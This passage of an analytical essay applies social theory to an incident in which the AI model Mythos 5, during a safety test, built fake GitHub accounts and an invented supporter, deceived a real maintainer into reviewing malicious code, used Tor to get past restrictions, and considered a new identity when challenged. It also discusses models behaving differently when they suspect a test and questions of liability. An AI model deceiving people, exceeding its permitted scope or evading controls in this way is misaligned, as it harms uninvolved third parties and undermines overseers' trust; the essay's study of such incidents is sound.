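- AISI's security monitoring, which noticed data leaving through Tor.

Tor got the model past GitHub's restrictions, but according to AISI it also set off the alarm that ended the attack. An investigator who asked only what the model was trying to do might overlook both effects. The instruction file is another example. It was there for an AI coding assistant, and Mythos 5 read it as a sign that the testers had planted the whole project for it to attack.

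Söderberg and Netzén complained that studies meant to treat people and things alike nearly always centre on a human who assembles the network. In this incident a machine, Mythos 5, assembled it. The model found a project, gathered accounts, anonymity software and imaginary supporters, and tried to win over the maintainer, much as Callon's biologists tried to win over fishermen and shellfish larvae. Callon's vocabulary fits an AI agent better than it fitted the larvae, because the model really did write to the maintainer and answer objections, whereas "negotiation" with larvae was only an analogy.

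The incident is also a better example of goal translation than Latour's gunman. AISI wanted to compare two simulated networks and gave the model a narrower goal, to get a piece of data. When permitted methods failed, the model needed a way into the network's software supply, then an account, an approval, a maintainer's trust, and finally a way to hide what it had done. It added one task inside another, like the chimpanzee that stops to sharpen its stick. The result was an attack on a stranger, which was not the model's original goal and which nobody at AISI or Anthropic had wanted.

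The model was still trying to get the data, so arguably only the means had changed, but those means now involved several days of work, with their own obstacles and repairs. According to AISI, when people challenged the code in public, the model considered adopting a new identity to continue. By then, almost all its effort was going into the relationship with the maintainer.

Venturini recalls Latour's point that translation (*traduction*) is always a kind of treachery (*trahison*). On this view, "against its developers" describes something ordinary, because aims always change when others carry them out. The people behind the model also had different aims. AISI had removed the filters to see the full extent of what it could do, while Anthropic had trained it to be honest. This view usefully corrects the idea that a machine turned on a united set of makers. But the phrase would then apply equally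 to drivers who slow down for a speed bump to protect their suspension rather than the students, and most people think Mythos 5 did something worse.

Researchers in this tradition are good at tracing how a guess comes to be treated as a fact. In *Laboratory Life* (1979), Latour and Steve Woolgar described how scientific statements lose their qualifications as colleagues repeat them, until nobody writes "these results suggest". Similarly, the model's summary of its own work called real people "personas", as if someone had established this. But Mythos 5 also attacked in the replays, which omitted that wording, so the wording cannot have been the main cause. When Järviniemi and colleagues asked the model about the maintainer after each turn of a replay, it also called this person simulated more often as the work went on, although the evidence gave it no reason to.

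Those replays come close to the comparison that Latour's definition requires, in which only one actor changes. Facts about the maintainer in the summary did not affect the attack rate, but an explicit order not to attack changed it substantially, as did replacing Mythos 5 with Opus 5.5. A researcher applying Latour's test therefore need not give every item on the list equal weight. However, the experiments did not vary two items that matter. AISI kept the filters off for every model, and the simulations always offered something that looked like the open internet, so nobody knows how much the filters alone would have prevented.

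### Opening the test equipment

Before July, testers treated this kind of set-up as finished equipment. Like Latour's projector, it attracted attention only when it went wrong. The investigators then found that it depended on several separate decisions, each of which had looked sensible. AISI admits that it had judged the risk of internet access acceptable for earlier models and didn't revisit that judgment quickly enough as models became more capable. The internet connection was the same as before, but it became dangerous because the testers had given a more capable model access to it.

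AISI has since decided that testers must justify internet access each time, that software should monitor runs in real time, and that someone should check that each task can be solved by the intended route. Anthropic confirms that internet access is no longer standard in AISI's hacking tests. An actor-network theorist would recommend much the same changes, though AISI decided on them without using the theory.

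Venturini would look for the remedy in laws, economic incentives and political pressure. He argues that people who oppose an industry will use these tools, whereas people who fear a rogue machine will try to unplug it with mathematics or engineering. He thinks the industry's opponents have understood the problem, because no technology breaks free of its network and the real danger comes from the companies AI depends on. He expects those companies to use AI for the dull task of holding people's attention for advertisers.

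Some of his premises are out of date. In 2023 he thought chatbots were good at writing and only so-so at reasoning, but Mythos 5 planned an attack over many steps and changed its story when a stranger saw through it. He also thought AI needed one large group of people to write its examples and another to judge its answers. He made an exception for tasks in which success is easy to define, such as chess and security attacks, where machines can improve by competing with each other. His argument about human examples therefore applied least to skills like hacking, even then. Developers now also use automatic scoring for much of programming and mathematics.

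Venturini's claim about dependence has held up better. Mythos 5 ran on computers that AISI controlled, so AISI could end every run within an hour of the alarm. Unplugging the machine worked, and he is wrong to treat it as something from films. But the model's accounts and messages stayed on GitHub after the runs ended, and AISI had to work with GitHub to remove them.

Venturini also borrows from Latour the idea of felicity conditions, the conditions under which an action counts as successful, and this is the most useful part of his article for the Mythos 5 case. In a hacking challenge of this kind, the model succeeds if it retrieves the data, whether or not it deceives anybody along the way. Anthropic judged the same run by a different condition and called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty", as Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026) reports. A model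 trained on tasks that have only the first condition may well neglect the second.

### Deviance among machines

Campedelli goes further than Venturini in treating AI agents as members of society. Criminologists have mostly used AI to forecast crime or studied how people commit crimes with it. An earlier classification also included crimes *by* AI, such as an AI agent buying illegal goods online, but Campedelli thinks it was still based on the idea that a human was in charge. He wants criminologists to treat AI agents as having agency with computational, social and legal dimensions.

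He is most concerned with agents that deal with one another without a human in between, which he thinks is the kind of case criminologists know least about. Such agents can learn from each other and coordinate, and may do things that nobody programmed. There was a small example in the AISI runs, where one agent left accounts for other agents, with instructions for reusing them. The most serious conduct, however, was one agent's attempt to deceive people, which is a different kind of case.

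His three terms for misconduct are helpful:

- *Deviant* behaviour departs from technical, social or ethical expectations, whether or not it breaks a formal rule. Writing to a stranger under false names is at least this.
- *Unlawful* behaviour breaks codified rules, which in his definition include contracts. GitHub confirmed to AISI that some of the agents' actions violated its terms of service.
- *Criminal* behaviour falls under criminal law, and he lists unauthorised intrusion into computer systems as an example. Here it would be for a court to decide whether the attempts qualify.

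The classification of the AISI case is a reconstruction using Campedelli's categories, which avoid the common mistake of treating unexpected behavior as rule-breaking. Mythos 5 could deviate badly from what its testers expected without breaking any of their written rules.

The theory contributes less to Campedelli's argument than he suggests. He says that it removes the hierarchy between humans and non-humans, so that criminologists can take AI agents seriously. But he also calls these agents completely different from older statistical software, because they can communicate, plan and perceive their surroundings. A simple program that predicts which prisoners will reoffend makes a great difference to people's lives, so under the theory it is as much an actant as Mythos 5. Treating humans and non-humans alike lets him bring AI agents into criminology, but he can exclude the simple program only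 by appealing to what the agents can do.

### A lie and a bad connection

Actor-network theory may have the same difficulty distinguishing planned deception from a part that failed. The four other incidents that Anthropic studied are a good comparison because a configuration mistake had connected models to the internet after the testers had told them they were offline. Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts for similar cases and found the same four and no others as serious.

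In those cases a setting failed and misled the model. At AISI the testers had deliberately left the connection on, and the model invented people to mislead someone else. The mistaken connection and the invented people are both actants because each changed what happened, so just listing them would miss the most important difference between the two events.

A patient researcher could still find the difference between a wrong setting and Mythos 5 by following what each did next. A wrong setting stays wrong in the same way until somebody corrects it, and it does not respond to criticism. Mythos 5 responded to the outside developer's warning by offering reassurances and pretending to make a repair. Latour's rule of symmetry allows researchers to report this difference in conduct, and only forbids them from deciding beforehand which of the two will behave that way.

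To call the conduct deception, however, the researcher has to compare what the model told people with what it had worked out for itself. That requires a concept of representing something to oneself, which the definition of an actor deliberately leaves out. The distinction also matters for prevention, because engineers can fix a bad setting once, but a model that plans around obstacles may find another route when they block the first.

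The two kinds of failure can also occur together. XenoSpectrum describes one of Anthropic's earlier incidents, in which Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to the public index of Python software. A bad connection had put the model online, but the model itself built the package and chose where to upload it. Anthropic rated this about as serious as the AISI case, though it thought the model had strayed somewhat less from its task at AISI because it had tried permitted methods first.

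### The test as part of the result

A new materialist would treat the model, the test and the testers as one assemblage, and would not attribute the action to any single member. Fox's study of AI takes this approach, but all four of his cases worked as intended, so the description of Mythos 5 has to be based on Bennett and Barad.

Bennett would probably notice that the accounts on GitHub, like the rubbish she wrote about, went on having effects after their maker had finished with them. Similarly, Järviniemi and colleagues found that when models in the replays stopped attacking, they typically left their earlier actions against the maintainer in place. A malicious change that nobody withdraws can still do harm if someone approves it later. This suggests that testers should check whether a model clears up after itself as well as whether it stops, and the suggestion holds even if the code is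 not alive in any sense.

For Bennett, "against its developers" would mean only that the assemblage produced something its human members had not expected, as a gravel road can take a cyclist where she did not steer. Barad would question the phrase itself, because it assumes that the developers and the model are separate parties with settled aims. AISI's definition of alignment depends on that separation, since it refers to the limits given to a model. In this case, nobody had given the model the most important limit, which was only an expectation in the testers' minds.

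Barad's idea of the agential cut also applies to the disagreement over the maintainer. Mythos 5 treated the maintainer as part of the test, while AISI did not. The model was also inconsistent about where the test ended. In AISI's later scenarios, it concluded at one point in its written reasoning that it was talking to the real GitHub, because no simulation could have forged the site's security certificate, and at another that everything about the site was simulated. Those scenarios were simulated, so its reasoning about the certificate was wrong. In July the site was real. The maintainer was a person who had never agreed to be in the test, and neither the setup of the equipment nor what the model or the testers counted as part of the test could change that.

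Barad's account of measurement is more promising. If the apparatus is part of what a physicist measures, a model's score describes the model together with its test. AISI's equipment is an unusually good example. Järviniemi and colleagues used Anthropic's Opus 5 to run the simulations, including the replies from websites and people, and to classify what the models did. Opus 5 was also one of the eight models they tested. Like Bohr's stick, which can be either an instrument or an object, it was part of the instrument in every run and the object in some.

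The same approach applies to the finding that some models say they are being tested. Mythos 5 rarely mentioned in its written reasoning that it might be in an alignment test. When the researchers asked it afterwards what the exercise was for, it said 45 per cent of the time that an alignment test was at least part of the purpose. Anthropic uses a third method on its own audits, in which an investigator with tools for reading a model's internal activity looks for signs that awareness of a test influenced what the model did. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives the results as 32 per cent of transcripts for Opus 5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1, 36 per cent for Opus 5.5 and 43 per cent for Mythos 5.2.

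These figures come from different tasks and different methods, so they shouldn't be compared as if they measured the same thing. To that extent, they support Barad's advice to report a result together with the equipment that produced it. Anyone reporting that Opus 5.5 never attacked should also report that it often suspected it was being tested.

People who worry about models that recognise tests think there is a fact about what Opus 5.5 would do if it noticed no sign of a test, and that the test hides this fact. Their view is very like the idea Bohr rejected, that the detector disturbs a path the electron already has. The important difference is that a model, unlike an electron, reads its surroundings and draws conclusions. Its behaviour is closer to that of factory workers who slow the machines to the legal speed when they see the inspector coming.

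Suppose a model attacks whenever it detects no sign of a test and holds back whenever it detects one. Its conduct varies with the apparatus, but it follows the same rule throughout and would still follow it in the next test and in ordinary use, so the rule is a property of the model. DeLanda's version of the theory can accommodate such a property more easily than Barad's can, because in his version parts keep their identity when they move between assemblages.

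### What would each account lead us to expect?

Barad's reading implies that attack rates will change when testers change the test, even if the model stays the same. Testers already know this, and it doesn't predict whether the rates will rise or fall. Other people have made predictions that are easier to disprove. If better training made Anthropic's newer models safe, as the company suggests, they should keep refusing in tests they can't recognise. If they behaved well because they recognised the test, the attack rate should rise as the tests become more realistic. Järviniemi and colleagues read some of the transcripts and found that models that suspected a test of their alignment generally did not attack. This supports the second prediction but doesn't prove it.

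Testers could find out by running the same scenario in several versions, some with obvious signs of a test and some with hardly any. According to cheema, Anthropic permits its models to notice tests but wants them to behave the same either way, and its latest system card has almost nothing on how far they do. A new materialist would have good reason to ask for such an experiment, but she could accept either result, so her theory does not predict one.

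There is no untouched setting to compare the tests with, either, because even ordinary use has its own logs, filters and instructions. Models also sometimes mistake ordinary use for a simulation. Järviniemi and colleagues cite OpenAI's finding that statements of this kind appeared in 0.76 per cent of its internal traffic. They conclude that testers should count bad behaviour as evidence even when the model says that nothing is real. This advice is sound on all three accounts, because Mythos 5 said that a real person was not real.

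The actor-network account gives more specific expectations than Barad's, though these too are reconstructions. If aims change at each obstacle, closing one route should lead to a new detour rather than end the attempt. AISI's results match this expectation for some models but not others. When Mythos 5 did not deliver an attack, the cause was mostly practical obstacles, such as a CAPTCHA on the sign-up page, so it would probably have attacked more often if attacking had been easier. Opus 5 mostly held back because it judged the attack harmful or outside its task. Predicting which models will look for a detour therefore requires knowing something about the model as well as its network.

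Marxists would expect more incidents wherever companies compete to sell agents that finish difficult tasks, and would expect those companies to start by fixing the problems that put off customers. This forecast is plausible but vague, since it includes no rate or date. It would be weakened if equally capable publicly owned models misbehaved just as often.

The table compares the three accounts. Its entries are reconstructions, except for most of the remedies in the actor-network column, which AISI has adopted.

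| | Marxist | Actor-network | New materialist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of analysis | The company, its workers and customers, and the people whose past work the model draws on | The chain of people and things that each made a difference | The model, test and testers as one assemblage |
| Cause of the attack | Competition to sell a model that can hack and that finishes its tasks | A series of detours, which the open connection and missing filters made possible | The combined effect of all the parts, with no single author |
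| "Against its developers" | Against the owner's interests, though in line with what the owner sells | Aims that changed as they passed from testers to model to GitHub | A result that none of the people involved expected; for Barad, the phrase wrongly assumes separate parties |
| Prediction | More incidents wherever companies compete to sell such agents | A new detour when testers block the old one | Different results when the test changes, in no stated direction |
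| Remedy | Legal access to training records, and public control over which skills companies build | Limits on internet access, live monitoring, and tasks that can be solved as intended | Tests in several versions, with each score reported alongside its conditions |

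## Who is answerable on each account?

If people let a company blame its AI agent for damage, nobody answers for the damage, because the agent has no money and cannot appear in court. In *Agents Without Agency*, Timaite and Castelle (2025) argue that talk of AI agents is convenient for companies that may later want to avoid blame this way. They also think the talk is mistaken because, in their view, a model could not have agency by itself.

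### Agency as something people grant

Timaite and Castelle read AI papers from the mid-1990s onwards to see how researchers define an agent. They searched Google Scholar, followed citations backwards and forwards, and chose a small number of definitions that they considered typical. They then checked definitions against a list from the linguistic anthropologists N. J. Enfield and Paul Kockelman. The first three items concern flexibility, or what an agent can do, and the last three concern accountability, or how others treat it:

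- *Control:* it can determine whether some visible behaviour occurs.
- *Composition:* it can design its behaviour to accomplish something.
- *Anticipation:* it can foresee how others will react.
- *Evaluation:* others praise or blame it and can ask for its reasons.
- *Entitlement:* it has a right to behave as it does.
- *Obligation:* it has a duty to do so.

All six 1990s definitions in their comparison include control and composition. Only Cristiano Castelfranchi, who studied multi-agent systems, went further, expecting agents to anticipate one another and return favours. None of the six mentions praise, blame or rights. Six hand-picked definitions can't show how common this omission was, but they include the one in Russell and Norvig's standard textbook.

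Timaite and Castelle find that researchers treat agency as a quantity in recent papers. Alan Chan and colleagues wrote in 2023 about systems with "increasing agency" without defining agency directly, and an OpenAI white paper that year discussed "agenticness" as a potentially helpful property. Timaite and Castelle reply that people attribute agency to one another, and sometimes to things, and can disagree about who or what has it. In one experiment, some people who had talked to a chatbot regarded it as an agent and others did not.

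They take this idea from earlier sociologists and anthropologists. In a 1994 article on what makes a fetus an agent, Monica Casper argued that attributing agency is political, because crediting nonhumans with it can draw attention away from human power. In 2016 Lucy Suchman and Jutta Weber argued that the autonomy of autonomous weapons is an effect of how people talk about machines and work with them, rather than a capacity inside the weapon. In 2024 Fabian Anicker and two colleagues asked under what conditions people start to treat AI systems as agents.

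Timaite and Castelle use these arguments against two older views. They say that analytic philosophers put agency inside an individual, usually as intentions, and model it on adult human minds, which risks excluding children. In their view, actor-network theorists avoid this mistake by treating agency as an effect, but they leave the categories "human" and "nonhuman" largely unexamined and neglect power and accountability.

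Neither criticism is completely fair. A definition of agency that leaves out children may be a bad one, but that doesn't show that agency isn't a property. Callon and Latour did say they wanted to explain how people come to separate society from nature. The complaint about accountability is stronger, since Sayes, who defends Latour, conceded much the same.

If agency depends on recognition, institutions can grant it for limited purposes and take it away. Anicker and colleagues call this social licensing, and Timaite and Castelle want regulators to issue actual licences. Their example is the driverless car, which California has allowed to drive under set conditions and with insurance. The state has also withdrawn that permission. Timaite and Castelle oppose legal personhood for AI agents because it would permit "agency washing", in which a company escapes liability for what its product does.

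An opinion piece in Undark (2026) makes a similar proposal for "authorized agency", in which an institution would give each AI agent an "authority envelope" stating what it may do and to whom. AISI's instructions to Mythos 5 listed forbidden targets, whereas an envelope lists permitted ones. An envelope might not have stopped the model, which did not always follow the list, but it would have made clear whether the maintainer was a permitted target.

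### Capacity and standing

There is a good case that Mythos 5 meets the first three items on the list. It controlled what it posted, composed an attack, and invented a second person to vouch for its code, presumably because it expected the maintainer to find this reassuring. The case for the other three is much weaker. Mythos 5 had no right to be on GitHub under false names, and although it can give reasons on request, nobody can hold it accountable for them.

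This result poses a difficulty for Timaite and Castelle. Control, composition and anticipation are capacities, and a system can have them regardless of what anyone attributes to it. In their simulations, Järviniemi and colleagues judged Mythos 5 and Opus 5.5 by the same standard, so a difference in attribution can't explain why Mythos 5 often attacked and Opus 5.5 never did.

*Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) takes nearly the opposite view. It treats a system's agency as the source of problems such as deception and resistance to shutdown, and warns that regulators lack tools to measure or control it. Much of this disagreement would disappear if the two sides used "capacity" for what a model can do and "standing" for what other people grant it. Regulators need to know about both, just as they test a person's driving before granting a licence.

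Timaite and Castelle distrust many experiments that find deception in language models, because researchers often tell the model that it wants something and so treat it as an agent before the experiment begins. They compare these researchers to Azande witch-doctors in central Africa, who used divination to find the hidden culprit behind a misfortune. The warning is fair for some experiments, but it applies less well to the original AISI runs, in which the testers were measuring hacking skill and had not asked for deception.

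They also predicted that 2025 would not be "the year of the AI agent", partly because it sounded absurd to blame an AI agent or exchange gifts with one. Companies have since given agents a great deal of programming to do without settling whether it makes sense to treat them in these ways. An AI can evidently be useful or dangerous long before anyone knows how to hold it to account.

### Did Anthropic blame its model?

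Anthropic admitted a fault in its product when it assessed Mythos 5's conduct. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) quotes the assessment as calling the episode "a serious failure of alignment", and alignment is what Anthropic's training is supposed to produce. The same assessment called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty". People normally use that word of one another, so a reader who saw it on its own might wrongly think the company was blaming the model, as an employer might blame a member of staff.

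The admission describes what the model did but doesn't explain what in its training produced that conduct. According to Bot Mutiny, Anthropic also said that the mistake in the instructions had made success within the rules very difficult, if not impossible, and that the safeguards on its public model would have flagged the behaviour immediately. AISI had written those instructions and switched the safeguards off.

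Anthropic's first response had a similar emphasis. Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes the company's call for a broader conversation about how to evaluate capable agents safely. So if Anthropic shifted responsibility at all, it was towards the testers rather than the model.

The testers accepted some of the responsibility. AISI described the agents' conduct as "autonomous, unsanctioned action", which could have served as an excuse, but it also acknowledged that its own design choices had partly enabled the behaviour. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, who founded Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, also blamed people, saying that the failure common to several recent incidents was a lack of monitoring.

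People affected by a machine's actions can also still hold the humans behind it responsible. In another test, one of Anthropic's models sent Philadelphia's police an invented tip about an unsolved homicide. Bot Mutiny reports that the police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting this "unacceptable", a complaint about the people in charge. Timaite and Castelle themselves cite an experiment which found that when a robot does harm, people tend to look for a human to hold accountable.

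This evidence counts against the idea that calling a model an agent automatically protects its maker, but companies may still try the excuse. The attack on the software project failed, so Anthropic faced no large claim for damages and risked little by being candid. FirstEnergy had much more at stake after the 2003 blackout, and it spread the responsibility as widely as it could.

### What the law requires

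The Record reports that such incidents have raised questions about liability and disclosure. Legislators have answered some of them without deciding whether models act.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most computationally demanding models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, they have 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority. The statute covers four kinds of incident:

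- someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, or alters or steals them, and death or injury results;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and does harm;
- a developer loses control of a model and this causes death or injury;
- a model deceives its own developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

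A catastrophic risk is, roughly, a risk that one incident will kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The incident must also take one of several forms, one of which is conduct without meaningful human oversight that is a cyberattack, or that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human had committed it. This comparison let the drafters describe the conduct and require the developer to report it without saying whether a model can commit a crime.

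The AISI incident probably didn't meet the definition, because there was no evidence that anyone had been hurt and Mythos 5 deceived strangers rather than Anthropic. The high threshold leaves out many incidents people would want to know about, though this has nothing to do with how the law treats agency.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The news site The Paypers reported in November 2026 that developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to report critical safety incidents within 72 hours and could face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation. Under this law too, the developer is answerable whether or not philosophers conclude that the model acts.

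Another California law, AB 316, deals with the excuse that worries Timaite and Castelle. Since January 2026, it has barred defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from defending a civil claim by saying that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still argue that they could not have foreseen the harm or that somebody else shares the fault. The law leaves open whether an AI system can be autonomous.

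Employment law already makes one party answerable for what another agent does. If a delivery driver runs someone over at work, her employer usually has to pay, although she is an agent in every sense. Timaite and Castelle mention legal scholars who would apply the same principle to AI agents, which cannot pay for anything themselves. However, employers can often escape liability when an employee does something unconnected with the job, and a company might argue that a model's attack on a stranger falls under this exception. That would be a poor argument in the case of Mythos 5, because the model attacked the project to finish its task.

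### Owners

Marxists would hold the owners answerable. This is practical because the owner of a model can retrain it, withdraw it from sale and pay compensation. It also fits the new statutes fairly well, although those statutes impose duties on developers because of what they build and do not object to private ownership.

But an account that names only owners leaves out AISI. The institute did not own Mythos 5 or run it for profit, but its decisions helped make the attack possible. A Marxist could reply that governments have to test such models because companies compete to build them. Even if that is true, it doesn't excuse a public body for failing to monitor its own test.

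An even stronger objection is that this account may neglect the model's own tendencies. Anthropic replayed the attack many times without real internet access. According to Bot Mutiny, Mythos 5 began the attack in 83 per cent of replays that started early. The rate fell to 13 per cent when researchers edited the model's earlier reasoning to note that its actions might harm real people. When replays started in the middle of the attack or later, the model stopped on its own in only 2 per cent, or 5 per cent when researchers edited the record to show that the developers were real.

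AISI's researchers had found that telling the model about the maintainer made no difference, but they began their replays just before the model submitted the malicious code. Both results make sense if the model becomes harder to divert as an attack proceeds. Anthropic suggests that something like "momentum" explains this, though it relied partly on AI classifiers whose judgments it could not fully check by hand.

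If this is right, an intervention is much more useful before the attack than during it, and nobody could have learnt that from Anthropic's financial accounts or its list of shareholders. A Marxist can fairly answer that the owner of a boiler that explodes should pay for the damage whether or not he understands steam. That settles who is liable, but an inspector still has to know something about boilers to prevent another explosion.

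### Networks

Actor-network theorists spread responsibility across everyone and everything that made a difference, as Latour said of the gunman and the gun. On this account, responsibility again extends to AISI, along with the faulty instructions and GitHub's sign-up checks. This resembles what happened in October, when the institute and the company each described their own failings.

The main danger is the problem the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum called "many hands", in which each of the many people who contributed to a harm can point to the others. Actor-network theory also counts things as contributors, and things cannot apologise or pay compensation. A missing filter may explain part of what happened at AISI, but the people who switched it off have to answer for that part.

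The legal scholars Anna Beckers and Gunther Teubner have tried to turn the approach into workable law. In a 2022 book they borrow the word "actant" and propose different rules for different cases. Where a firm delegates a task to an AI system, the firm would be liable much as an employer is. Where people and machines act as a close-knit group, the group would be liable as an enterprise. Where many systems interact so closely that nobody can trace the harm to one of them, a fund would pay. This answers much of the objection, but only because people and companies provide the money in all three cases, even though machines share in the action.

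### Responses

For Bennett, responsibility lies mainly in how people respond to the assemblages they belong to. She suggests that people should ask whether they are part of one that is likely to do harm and, if so, whether they can leave it or steer it elsewhere. AISI did something similar when it changed its tests after July. It now states that test environments must prevent harm "regardless of whether [the models] behave as expected". Testers can follow that rule without settling why Mythos 5 attacked.

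This way of thinking helps people decide what to do next, but it offers little guidance on what they owe for what has already happened. Undark lists things an AI agent cannot truly do after causing harm, including repairing the damage, apologising and asking forgiveness. People can do all of these, and someone who has been harmed may want them as much as a better test next time.

Everyone in an assemblage also has to respond, including those who never chose to join it. The maintainer responded very well to Mythos 5 by refusing the code. On Bennett's account, that was a responsible act by one participant among many. But it was also unpaid work that other people's decisions had forced on a stranger, and her theory gives no clear reason why those people should bear the burden instead of the maintainer.
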